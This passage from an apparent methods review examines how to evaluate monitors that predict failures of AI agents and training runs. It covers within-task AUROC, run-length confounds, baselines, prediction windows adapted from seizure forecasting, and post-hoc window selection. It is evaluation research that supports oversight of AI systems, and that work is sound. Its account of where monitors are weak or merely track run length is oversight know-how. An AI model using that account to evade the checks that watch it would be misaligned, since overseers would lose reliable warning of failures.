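The weak results might reflect weak predictors, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested monitors that others had designed. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) map which kinds of action follow which and predict failure from a run's path through the map. They report an AUROC of up to 0.94, and 0.799 on SWE-agent runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt this monitor from its description and got 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, so the copy appears faithful. After one turn, its AUROC was 0.565 pooled across tasks and 0.507 within task. They set such checkpoints by turn count because setting them at a fixed fraction of a run requires knowing its final length in advance.

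EarlyEval (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), whose code has been released, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500. Across 14 variants, the within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step. It was still below 0.58 at the end of the run, when the pooled AUROC was as high as 0.77.

EarlyEval is meant to make benchmarking cheaper by ending a run once its result is predictable, and knowing that a task is hard is useful for that. Shi and colleagues saved 26% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified and almost exactly reproduced the ranking of 16 agents. The retest shows only that the same scores would be a poor guide to which attempt at a given task to stop.

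Activation probes could in principle detect trouble that the transcript does not show. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the Latent Programming Horizons runs through the two open models that had produced them, and trained linear probes on the activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. The probes themselves worked, since they could identify the code repository almost perfectly from the same activations and reached an AUROC of 1.000 when the researchers planted a feature that encoded the outcome. With 142 usable tasks for Laguna-XS.2, the test could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a small effect such as 0.53.

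Bulut found a similar drop in mathematics. A probe on the first four tokens of an answer predicted correctness with a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result. The same probe scored 0.496, about chance, when right and wrong answers were compared within each of the 22 problems that had enough of both. A different probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average activations, reached 0.556 after 32 tokens.

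Other experiments have found clearer signals when comparing answers to the same question. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a 2026 study of self-distillation, a probe ranked right answers over wrong ones to the same question at a rate well above chance, though on every data set it did worse than when ranking answers across questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe before the model had stated its answer. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for question features and the model's token probabilities. The interval is wide (64% to 83%) but excludes chance. Run-specific information therefore exists in some settings, and the negative results for coding agents apply mainly to the first few turns.

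### Run length

Many monitors use signs that accumulate as a run goes on, such as errors and repeated commands. This is risky because longer runs are not always more likely to fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But when different agents were compared on the same task, successful runs were longer in 63% of the 416 tasks that only some agents solved, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

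Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, which helps explain the first result. The second comparison fixes the task but not the agent, and agents that investigate and test more may both take longer and succeed more often. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task. On the Laguna-XS.2 runs, a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best activation probe at all four checkpoints. Within tasks, the baseline's AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, about chance.

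Comparing runs at the same step removes differences in the number of steps taken. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for a small language model trained to recognise failing coding runs. At the fifth tool call, the model's AUROC was 0.642 on SWE-bench Verified runs. For later checks, the paper grouped readings by how much the run had cost so far and compared them only within each group. A baseline that used only the step count then scored between 0.471 and 0.528, below the trained monitor in every setting. These comparisons control for length but not task difficulty, because each agent attempted each task only once.

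### CURA, a monitor for computer-use agents

Kumar and colleagues made length the main rival to their own monitor, CURA. Their agent attempted each of its 361 desktop tasks once, and the 71 failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long as the successful ones. CURA combines eight measurements of four kinds:

- Effort is the number of output tokens and the number of steps.
- Signs of trouble in the reasoning include phrases such as "going in circles", announcing a change of approach while repeating a recent action, and pressing the Escape key often.
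- Unusual steps are those whose duration, token count, reasoning length or effect on the screen differs from the same type of action in successful runs.
- Visual surprise measures how far the next screen differs from the prediction of a model trained on successful runs.

A logistic regression combines these measures into one score for the finished run. Its AUROC of 0.828 was not significantly higher than the token count's 0.802 (*p* = 0.10). In a stricter version, the researchers refitted every component and reselected the signals without the runs being scored, and the AUROC fell to 0.802, the same as the token count's. On a weaker agent with 7 billion parameters, the full combination had an AUROC of 0.768, lower than the 0.784 for the two effort measures alone.

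A total that is known only when the run ends cannot trigger an alarm, so Kumar and colleagues also compared alarms during the run. At each step, CURA's online version adds up six standardised signals to give a step score *S*ₜ, and then updates a running total:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5)

The effect of an isolated odd step on this total fades, while persistent trouble raises the total until it crosses the threshold. The researchers built a second alarm of the same form from token counts alone, and a third that goes off at a fixed step. They set all three thresholds by the same procedure, with the same limit on false alarms per run.

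| Limit on false alarms | Failures caught by CURA | By token counts | By a fixed step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 of 71 | 19 | 13 (step 74) |
| 10% | 30 of 71 | 24 | 24 (step 40) |
| 20% | 43 of 71 | 27 | 33 (step 26) |

At the 10% limit, half of CURA's correct alarms came at least 31 steps before the end, and CURA caught six more failures than the token alarm. If it also caught every failure the token alarm did, a paired test would give *p* = 0.03. Any failures that only the token alarm caught would raise that value. CURA's lead is larger at the 20% limit. All the figures in the table come from the successful runs used to set the thresholds. On held-out successful runs, CURA stayed within the limits, and its detection rates were 24%, 41% and 56%. The table is the fairer comparison because the baselines have no held-out figures.

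CURA therefore appears to add some information beyond run length when it has to act early. Whether it can tell a failing run from a hard task is unknown, because all 20,590 pairs of a failed and a successful run compare different tasks. Some of its information probably concerns the task, since a risk score computed from the agent's initial feasibility check, before work began, already had an AUROC of 0.69. The AUROC was 0.74 after planning and rose to 0.81 by step 15. That last rise could come from the run going wrong or from the task's difficulty becoming more obvious, and only repeated attempts at the same task could show which.

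### When difficulty is the useful part

A monitor that recognises hard tasks is still worth having for some decisions. If people can review only 50 of today's 1,000 runs, and each run is a different task, they want the 50 most likely to fail, whatever the reason, so pooled performance is the relevant measure.

Knowing how difficult tasks are also helps in allocating computing power. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated an operator with a fixed token budget who wants to solve as many tasks as possible. On the runs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a budget of 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53. A policy that started from another model's results and favoured tasks with a high chance of success relative to the tokens they needed solved 162. A policy that knew every success rate exactly would have solved 173. The simulation made the problem easier by giving the policies each task's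 average token use in advance. Starting from another model's results can also be worse than starting with no information. On SWE-rebench, the first approach solved 46 tasks and the second solved 53.

This reply has two limits. An operator who has to complete a particular task gains nothing from learning that other tasks are easier, although a warning that the task is hard could justify using a stronger model from the start. Much of the information about difficulty is also available before the run, from the task description or past attempts, so the operator may not need a monitor to get it. Stopping an attempt already under way requires evidence about that attempt, and these early monitors were far less accurate within tasks than they would need to be for stopping to be worthwhile.

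### The cost of repeated runs, and the tasks that drop out

Measuring within-task AUROC requires several attempts at each task, which is expensive. Shi and colleagues list the cost of running three frontier models once through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified as $715 to $935. At that rate, ten attempts at each task would cost $7,150 to $9,350.

Comparing failed and successful runs of the same task requires tasks with both outcomes. If the agent solves a task with probability *q*, the chance of seeing both outcomes in *r* attempts is 1 − *q*ʳ − (1 − *q*)ʳ. For a task the agent solves half the time, this chance is 50% with two attempts and 94% with five. For a task it solves 90% of the time, the chance is 18% with two attempts, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

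The number of tasks needed follows from the standard error of the within-task AUROC for a monitor with no information:

SE = √[Σ*P*ᵤ*N*ᵤ(*P*ᵤ + *N*ᵤ + 1)/12] / Σ*P*ᵤ*N*ᵤ

With five failures and five successes per task, this standard error is 0.19 divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Detecting a true value of 0.60 with 80% probability requires about 29 such tasks, and detecting 0.55 requires 115. If 40% of tasks give both outcomes, as with Laguna-XS.2, finding 115 requires running about 290 tasks ten times each. That costs roughly $4,100 to $5,400 at the prices above, and more in practice because most tasks do not split evenly. Researchers can avoid this expense by using public collections of repeated runs if their monitor can process them.

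A more basic objection is that the within-task measure excludes tasks that always fail. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, all 19 agents failed the same 55 of the 500 tasks, and those tasks used 12.4% of all the computing. A monitor that detected a hopeless task halfway through would save money, but this would not raise its score. The measure also excludes tasks that always succeed, although a false alarm on one of them costs the operator as much as on any other task.

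An evaluator can report detection separately for tasks that failed on every attempt and compare it with a predictor that sees only the task description. If the monitor flags 80% of those runs by step 20 and the predictor flags 75% before the first step, the monitor has added little. Which tasks fall in this group also depends on the number of attempts, since a task with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of failing all ten.

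### Baselines to report

Any study of a failure monitor can include most of the following comparisons at little cost.

| Baseline | How to compute it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | A simple model using the task's text, subject and source | The monitor recognises hard tasks |
| Past attempts | The failure rate of the same model's other runs at the task | The same, with difficulty measured directly |
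| Model identity | Each model's average failure rate | The monitor recognises weak models |
| Length so far | Steps and tokens used when the monitor gives its score, or an alarm at a fixed step | The monitor recognises long runs |
| Simple statistics | Logistic regression or boosted trees on counts from the same transcript | A cheaper monitor would do as well |

The last row matters even for monitors built on large models. When Zhao and colleagues asked two language models to predict agents' failures and stagnation, the AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, indistinguishable from chance. A logistic regression on the same stretches of the runs reached 0.62 for failures. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe for wrong answers with boosted trees that used eleven features of the text. The probe scored 0.81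 and the trees 0.77 to 0.78. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance for concluding that the probe used information from the activations.

Each baseline has to score the same runs at the same moment as the monitor, with the same limit on false alarms. The evaluator should report the difference in performance between the monitor and each baseline, with a confidence interval, and test whether adding the monitor to the baselines improves their predictions. If tasks have repeated attempts, the evaluator should also report the within-task and pooled AUROCs, the weight *w*, and the number of tasks with both failed and successful runs.

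With one attempt per task, the best evidence that a monitor detects failing runs and not just hard tasks is improvement over a baseline that uses only the task. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) credits probes only with accuracy that features of the prompt can't explain. The baseline has to be strong, because a monitor can beat a crude estimate of difficulty just by estimating difficulty better. *Operational Proto-Introspection* used a strong baseline that included the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything. Adding activations from the first 48 tokens of the answer still raised the AUROC by 0.049, with an interval of 0.008 to 0.089.

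## Prediction windows fixed in advance

Even a monitor that beats all these baselines can get credit for luck. If it raises alarms often and the evaluator waits long enough after each one, a failure will eventually follow. The evaluator therefore has to fix the prediction window before the test.

Epilepsy researchers faced this problem more than two decades ago. Several groups had claimed to predict seizures from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, in some cases up to 90 minutes ahead. In *The seizure prediction characteristic*, Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003) objected that most of these groups had tested their methods on a few short recordings from before seizures and on little or no data from other times. The paper proposed a scoring scheme that seizure researchers still use, and that can be applied to AI failures by renaming its terms.

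### Gap, window and lead time

The scheme divides the time after an alarm into two periods. The first is the gap (Winterhalder's group called it the seizure prediction horizon), which is the time someone needs to react, so an alarm doesn't count as correct if the failure begins during it. The second is the prediction window (their seizure occurrence period), which starts when the gap ends. With a gap *g* and a window *w*, an alarm at time *a* is correct only if the failure begins between *a* + *g* and *a* + *g* + *w*.

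The evaluator sets the gap *g* and the window *w* in advance. The test then measures the lead time, which always lies between *g* and *g* + *w*.

In a hypothetical service that runs continuously, the gap is 2 hours, the window is 30 hours, and a failure begins at hour 100.

| Alarm at hour | Window | Type | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 to 72 | Early | False alarm, because the window closes before the failure |
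| 75 | 77 to 107 | Valid | Correct, with a lead time of 25 hours |
| 90 | 92 to 122 | Repeated | Part of the warning that began at hour 75 |
| 99, with no valid alarm before it | 101 to 131 | Late | Missed failure, because the failure comes during the gap |

Papers define these terms differently. In the 2003 scheme, "prediction horizon" means the gap, but in *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals* it means the whole period before a seizure in which an alarm counts. A reader comparing two studies has to check the definitions.

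Evaluations also need a rule for repeated alarms. The CSP and LDA study counts an alarm as part of an earlier one if it is of the same type and falls within the earlier alarm's horizon. Costa, Teixeira and Pinto (2024), in *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning*, instead silenced the monitor after each alarm until that alarm's window had closed. Silencing spares the user repeated alarms, but it can suppress a valid warning, so that the failure counts as missed. If the service monitor's first alarm came at hour 66, its window would close at hour 98, two hours before the failure. The monitor would be silent at hours 75 and 90, when an alarm would have been valid.

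Silencing also changes the false-alarm rate per hour. Suppose a monitor raises 20 false alarms in 1,000 healthy hours and stays silent for 32 hours after each. Dividing by all the hours gives 0.02 per hour, the rate an operator experiences. Costa and colleagues' formula divides only by the 360 hours in which the monitor could raise an alarm, which gives 0.056 per hour, nearly three times as high.

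### The chance of a random hit

A monitor that knows nothing still catches some failures if it raises alarms at random. Let it raise *r* alarms per hour on average, and divide the window into short intervals of length *i*. The chance of an alarm in any one interval is *ri*, so the chance of no alarm in the whole window is (1 − *ri*)^(*w*/*i*). As the intervals shrink, this approaches e^(−*rw*). The chance that random alarms hit a given failure is therefore

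*P* = 1 − e^(−*rw*)

The gap does not appear in the formula. Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues (2006) note in *Testing statistical significance of multivariate time series analysis techniques* that the gap moves the window without changing its length, so a longer gap makes the task harder for a real monitor but not for a random one.

For *N* independent failures, the number of random hits follows a binomial distribution. The chance of at least *n* hits is

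*p* = Σ (from *k* = *n* to *N*) C(*N*, *k*) *P*ᵏ(1 − *P*)^(*N* − *k*)

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* failures from *N*. Rasheed, Qadir and colleagues (2021) use both formulas together in *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction*, with a gap of 10 minutes and a window of 30.

Suppose the service monitor raises 0.02 false alarms per hour, and a valid alarm precedes 9 of 10 failures. The table shows how often random alarms at the same rate would do at least as well.

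| Window | Chance of hitting one failure at random | Random hits expected in 10 failures | Chance of 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 18% | 1.8 | 0.000002 |
| 30 hours | 45% | 4.5 | 0.005 |
| 50 hours | 63% | 6.3 | 0.07 |
| 100 hours | 86% | 8.6 | 0.60 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the 90% detection rate with a 30-hour window, but random alarms would match or beat that rate more than half the time with a 100-hour window. The result stops being significant at the 5% level once the window exceeds about 46 hours.

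These figures assume, among other things, that random alarms can overlap. If the monitor raises no new alarm until the last one's window ends, its windows never overlap, and 0.02 alarms per hour with 30-hour windows cover 60% of the time. A random monitor under the same rule would hit 60% of failures, and its chance of 9 or more hits rises from 0.005 to 0.046. *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* gives its random predictor the same rules as the real one, including the same warning duration and the same total time under warning.

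The formula also treats the false-alarm rate as known. Winterhalder and colleagues ask for at least 1/*r* hours of healthy recordings, which is 50 hours for a rate of 0.02 per hour. But one false alarm in 50 hours is compatible with any true rate from 0.0005 to 0.11 per hour. If the true rate were 0.11, random alarms would catch at least 9 of the 10 failures about 95% of the time. With 100 false alarms in 5,000 hours, the upper limit for the rate is 0.024, and random alarms at that rate would catch at least 9 failures only 1.4% of the time.

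Failures must also be independent. If several come within hours of each other, one alarm can cover them all by chance. Ten failures in five close pairs count as about five independent failures, so the probability in the 30-hour example rises from 0.005 to about 0.02. If the ten came in two bursts of five, it would be about 0.20. Seizure researchers often keep only the first seizure in a cluster. *Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device* (Nasseri, Pal Attia and colleagues, 2021) left out every seizure that came within four hours of another.

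Finally, the formula assumes that random alarms come at a constant rate. A service under heavy load may produce both more failures and more alarms. The monitor would then beat a constant-rate random predictor just by responding to load.

### Shuffling the failure times

An evaluator can drop some of these assumptions by leaving the monitor's alarms where they are and moving the failures. *Put your seizure prediction statistics to the test* proposed this method for seizures. It works as follows:

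1. Calculate the detection rate with the real failure times.
2. Move the failures to random times in the record and calculate the detection rate again, with the same gap and window.
3. Repeat this *m* times and count the *k* shuffles that do at least as well as the real times. The *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

The alarms keep their real pattern, including any bursts and silences, so the evaluator needs no formula for them. The shuffles can also preserve the pattern of failures, as when Nasseri and colleagues kept the number of seizures and the distribution of intervals between them. With 30 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.03, and the evaluator needs at least 199 to reach 0.005.

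Shuffling also shows how much AUROC can vary by chance when there are few failures. Nasseri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.88 for a patient with only three seizures in the test period. With 100 sets of random seizure times, that patient's AUROC averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the real result was only about 1.4 standard deviations above that average. For a patient with 11 test seizures, the standard deviation was 0.08.

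The comparison has to use the whole range of shuffled results, not just their average. Costa and colleagues placed each patient's seizures at random 30 times and used a *t*-test to check whether the real detection rate exceeded the average of the shuffles. This test is too lenient. Suppose a monitor catches one of three failures, and random alarms have a 20% chance of catching each one. The monitor's 33% would be significantly above the random average of 20% under the *t*-test, although random alarms catch at least one of the three failures 49% of the time. Even under this test, the study's simplest predictor beat chance in only 5 of 40 patients.

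Shuffling failure times destroys every link between failures and time, including links unrelated to the monitor's skill. Time of day was the most consistently important input in Nasseri and colleagues' seizure forecasts. A forecast based only on the hour when a patient usually has seizures could therefore do better on the real seizure times than on shuffled ones. If an AI service fails mostly during busy weekday hours, the evaluator can move each failure by a whole number of weeks, which preserves its hour and weekday. For a single training run, where both alarms and failures may become rarer over time, the evaluator can restrict the moves to the same phase of training.

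### Labels that depend on the window

A prediction window can also determine the labels used to train a monitor. Huang and colleagues trained separate versions of their PrefixGuard monitor to predict whether a run will end in failure within *H* further steps. For a run of *T* steps, step *t* gets a positive label if the run failed and *T* − *t* ≤ *H*. In a failed run of 20 steps with *H* = 3, steps 17 to 20 are positive and steps 1 to 16 are negative, even if the agent made its fatal mistake at step 5. With an unlimited *H*, every step of a failed run is positive.

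They tested between four and seven values of *H* on each of four benchmarks: WebArena, τ²-Bench, SkillsBench (varied tasks that agents attempt with written instructions called skills) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). False-alarm rates per run averaged between 7% and 13%, against a target of 10%. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the mean lead time as a share of the run, counting missed failures as zero.

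| Benchmark | *H* = 3 | Longest finite *H* | Unlimited *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51%, 4% | 55%, 10% (*H* = 9) | 66%, 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7%, 17% | 86%, 38% (*H* = 15) | 88%, 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74%, 6% | 55%, 33% (*H* = 32) | 70%, 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96%, 22% | 81%, 48% (*H* = 37) | 88%, 62% |

A larger *H* gave earlier alarms on every benchmark, but detection rose steadily only on WebArena. According to Huang and colleagues, a larger *H* labels many steps as risky long before anything has visibly gone wrong. This makes the labels noisier, so a threshold that keeps false alarms near 10% misses more failures.

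Huang and colleagues use *H* for the labels, but in scoring they count a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any point before the last step. TerminalBench's failed runs averaged 41 steps, so a mean lead time of 22% is about nine steps, three times the horizon of the *H* = 3 monitor. Under the seizure scheme with a three-step window, many of those alarms would count as false because they came too early. The 96% is therefore the share of failed runs with any alarm before the last step, and the share with an alarm in the last few steps may be much lower.

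With a short horizon, a monitor can also score well by noticing that a run is about to end. On τ²-Bench with *H* = 3, random scores get an AUPRC of about 0.09. A monitor that always recognised the last four steps of a run, but could not tell failures from successes, would get 0.34, the share of runs that failed. PrefixGuard's 0.70 is well above both, but 0.34 is the fairer baseline. AUPRC also cannot show which horizon is best, because the baseline changes with the horizon. With an unlimited *H*, PrefixGuard's AUPRC rises to 0.86, but random scores also rise to 0.43.

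### Predicting failures in training runs

Zhao and colleagues fixed the gap more strictly in their study of training runs. They collected 358 runs whose logs showed a failure: a jump in the loss that did not recover, a collapse in reward, values that were no longer finite, or a runaway KL divergence (a measure of how far reinforcement learning has moved a model from its starting version). Of these, 171 had enough data before the failure, and the researchers drew a random sample of 100 from them, stratified by type of failure and stage of training. They matched each sampled run with two healthy runs from the same source that logged the same kind of metric and had data at the same points.

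Each monitor received a stretch of the log that covered 10% of the run's planned budget and ended 2%, 5% or 10% of the budget before the failure. For a run that failed at 60% of its budget, a 10% gap meant the monitor received the log from 40% to 50%. It also received the same stretch from the two matched healthy runs. Otherwise, a monitor could have scored well based only on when in training failures tend to happen.

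| Monitor (AUROC) | 2% gap | 5% gap | 10% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees on curve statistics | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression on the main metric | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LC-PFN, a curve forecaster | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Failed runs in the test | 100 | 97 | 86 |

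The top four monitors are tied at the shortest gap, since each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05 or 0.06. All of them do worse when they have to warn earlier. Some early failures drop out at the longer gaps because too little of the log precedes them, so the columns do not compare exactly the same runs. However, the loss of 14 failures is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

Most of the usable signal comes from recent data. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna were given only the first 10% of a run, or only its settings, their AUROC was 0.53 to 0.56. The boosted trees' performance also depended on the type of failure. They predicted runaway KL divergence no better than chance at gaps beyond 10%, while their AUROC for reward collapses fell from 0.81 with no gap to 0.53 at a gap of 30%.

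A second test was closer to real use. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points between 10% and 90% of the budget, using everything logged up to that point, and could raise one alarm. For failed runs, all the checks came before the failure. Zhao and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using runs from other sources, to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Median lead time | Budget saved per failed run | Budget lost per healthy run |
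|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, trained to predict failure in the rest of the run | 41% | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 9% | 7% | 15% |
| Logistic regression, trained to predict failure in the next 10% | 35% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 8% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 6% | 4% | 16% |
| Loss-spike rule | 17% | 8% | 4% | 12% |

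Lead times and budgets are given as percentages of a run's planned budget. Zhao and colleagues excluded the rule that caught 51%, a threshold on KL divergence, from their ranking because 38 of the labels came from a KL criterion.

Alarms that fired at random on one in five healthy runs would also catch about one in five failures. The boosted trees catch about twice as many, while the loss-spike rule and GPT-5.6 Luna are indistinguishable from chance.

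This test had no limit on how early an alarm could come. At least half of the trees' correct alarms came 60% of the budget or more before the failure, which looks more like identifying risky runs near the start than detecting an approaching failure. With a window of 10% of the budget, those alarms would all be too early to count, and the trees would catch about 20% of the failures at most. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a median lead time of 9%, would keep more than half of its detections. The choice of window could therefore reverse their ranking.

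Both rankings are valid. An early alarm is more useful to a developer who wants to save computing costs, and the trees save the most. But with two healthy runs for each failure, stopping every run the trees flagged would have saved the equivalent of 20 full training budgets and wasted 34.

### Choosing a window from the response

Winterhalder and colleagues base both the gap after an alarm and the window that follows it on the response to the alarm. The gap must be at least as long as the response takes to work. An implanted device might need only seconds, while Costa and colleagues set a gap of 10 minutes so that a patient could take rescue medication. The longest acceptable window depends on how long the patient can tolerate the response, since a drug may have side effects and expecting a seizure at any moment is stressful.

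The same reasoning works for AI systems. Suppose that on a large training run an engineer needs 30 minutes to respond to an alarm, and saving an extra checkpoint takes another 30. The gap should be at least an hour. If the team then saves checkpoints more often and accepts the slowdown for one day, the window is 24 hours. For an agent that pauses as soon as an alarm sounds, the gap can be zero. If it keeps working while a person spends five minutes reading the transcript, the gap is the number of steps it takes in five minutes. (Whether the response would then prevent the failure is a separate question.)

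Gaps should be stated in the same units as the time needed to respond. A gap of 2% of the budget, as in Zhao and colleagues' test, is 43 hours in a 90-day training run and six minutes in a five-hour one. Percentages make it possible to pool runs of different lengths, but they do not show whether anyone would have had time to act.

A gap also protects against timing errors. Nasseri and colleagues ignored the last 15 minutes before each seizure, partly because the wristband's clock could drift by two minutes a day relative to the brain implant that recorded the seizures. Without that margin, some early detections would have looked like forecasts. Enforcing a gap requires accurate timestamps. One of Rasheed and colleagues' two test sets gave only a range for each recording's time, between 65 and 5 minutes before a seizure, so they could not confirm their 10-minute gap on it.

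Schelter and colleagues recommend first fixing the gap, the window and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The evaluator sets the threshold on healthy data to meet that rate, and only then counts the failures caught. The limit on false alarms should depend on how often failures happen. Winterhalder and colleagues considered a limit of 0.15 false alarms per hour, about the rate of seizures among hospital patients who had reduced their medication. At that limit, half of the alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every seizure. For patients at home, who have about three seizures a month, 97% of the alarms would be false.

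When the response is still unknown, no single window is obviously right. *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction* notes that seizure researchers have never agreed on one, though most of the best-performing windows lie between 30 and 60 minutes. Costa and colleagues tried seven windows, from 20 to 50 minutes, and chose one for each patient using only that patient's first three seizures. Testing it on later seizures avoided the inflated result that would come from choosing a window using the test failures themselves.

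The alternative is to declare several windows in advance and report the results for all of them. Winterhalder and colleagues did this for an established prediction method, using 582 hours of recordings and 88 seizures from 21 patients. At 0.15 false alarms per hour, the method caught 10% to 20% of seizures with windows of a few minutes. Detection rose faster than chance up to a window of 36 minutes and levelled off at about 50%. Beyond that, it rose only as fast as random alarms would have. If a study had reported only a window of several hours, the detection rate would have been higher, but readers couldn't have seen that the increase beyond 36 minutes was no better than chance.

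Evaluations should report the chance of a random hit beside each result. Suppose the service monitor catches 6 of 10 failures with a 10-hour window, 9 with a 30-hour window and all 10 with a 100-hour window. The probabilities that random alarms would do at least as well are 0.004, 0.005 and 0.23, respectively, so the perfect detection rate is the weakest evidence of the three.

Lead times need the same comparison, because a longer window lengthens them even for a monitor that alarms at random. At 0.02 random alarms per hour, the average lead time of chance hits is about 16 hours with a 30-hour window and 66 hours with a 100-hour window, plus the gap. The length of the recordings can have a similar effect. Ozdemir and Yildirim (2014) report in *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* that their system caught 84 of 87 seizures, on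 average 33 minutes ahead. They tested it on the 40 minutes before each seizure, and it made a decision every five minutes, so most alarms must have come at or near the first opportunity. The 33 minutes may reflect where the recordings began, and with longer recordings some of the same alarms might have started too early to count.

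## Windows, scoring rules and thresholds chosen after the results are seen

The chance of a random hit is a valid baseline only if nobody picked the window because it gave a good result. Suppose the invented service monitor raises 0.02 alarms per hour, and with a 30-hour window, a valid alarm precedes 5 of 10 failures. Random alarms at that rate would catch 5 or more about half the time, so the test gives no evidence that the monitor works. The team then examines the five misses.

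| Change | Reason the team gives | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Extend the window from 30 to 48 hours | One alarm came 40 hours before a failure | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Date one failure 20 hours earlier | A log shows an error at that time, which brings an alarm 60 hours before the outage into the window | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Drop two of the misses | A supplier's outage caused both | 7 of 8 (88%) |

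Each reason might be sound, but the team examined only the misses. If it had looked as hard at the hits, it might have found that a supplier's outage caused one of those too, or that another failure had begun before its alarm. Even if the team had planned every change in advance, 7 of 8 would be weak evidence, because random alarms with a 48-hour window hit 62% of failures and would do at least as well 13% of the time. A reader who is told only the 88% can't discover this.

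Evaluators have the most room to adjust when they date a failure. Shen and colleagues studied coding runs in which judges had marked the step where the agent made its first mistake. At most of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. An evaluator who wants an earlier or later date can usually find some support for it.

### Searching for the best window

An evaluator who tries several windows and reports the best gives a useless monitor several chances to pass. For example, a monitor that raises alarms at random, at a rate of 0.02 per hour, gets four chances if the evaluator tests it on 10 widely spaced failures with four windows, each at the 5% significance level.

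| Window | Chance of hitting one failure at random | Hits needed for *p* < 0.05 | Chance that random alarms get that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 15% | 4 | 4.8% |
| 12 hours | 21% | 5 | 4.2% |
| 18 hours | 30% | 6 | 4.9% |
| 24 hours | 38% | 7 | 4.2% |

The chance that at least one window gives a significant result is 10%, twice the intended error rate. The increase is less than fourfold because the windows overlap, so an alarm 7 hours before a failure counts in all four. Other choices overlap less. If the evaluator tries all four windows on each of three unrelated risk signals with the same alarm rate, the chance of at least one significant result rises to 27%.

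The shuffling test described earlier can correct for the search, provided that it repeats the search each time:

1. Calculate a *p*-value for each of the four windows with the real failure times, and keep the smallest.
2. Move the failures to random times, calculate all four *p*-values again, and keep the smallest.
3. Repeat step 2 another 998 times and count the *k* shuffles whose smallest *p*-value is at or below the real one. The corrected *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/1,000.

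Suppose the best real result is 5 hits with the 12-hour window, for which *p* = 0.042. About 69 in 1,000 searches on random alarms produce a *p*-value that low, so the corrected value is 0.07 and the result is no longer significant. The common shortcut of multiplying 0.042 by the number of windows would give 0.17, but that correction is stricter than necessary because the windows overlap.

The shuffles have to cover everything the evaluator tried, including alternative signals, failure dates and rules for excluding cases. A computer can't repeat a decision that someone made by reading through the misses, so only new failures can fairly test that kind of choice.

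### Checkpoints that need the length of the finished run

An evaluator's definition of "early" can also give a monitor information from the future. Many studies test predictions at a fraction of the run, such as 25%, but nobody can locate that point until the run has ended.

Suppose three successful runs last 20, 24 and 28 steps, and three failed runs last 40, 60 and 80. A quarter of the way through each run, a monitor has received 5, 6 and 7 steps of the successful runs and 10, 15 and 20 steps of the failed ones. The step count alone separates the two groups perfectly, even if nothing has yet gone wrong in any run. At step 5 of every run, the step count is the same, so its AUROC is 0.5.

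Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this effect on the SWE-agent data with their rebuilt copy of the action-map monitor by Cho and colleagues.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Monitor, at 25% of the run | 0.630 |
| Final length of the run, nothing else | 0.614 |
| Monitor, after a fixed number of tokens | 0.571 |
| Monitor, after a fixed number of turns | 0.566 |

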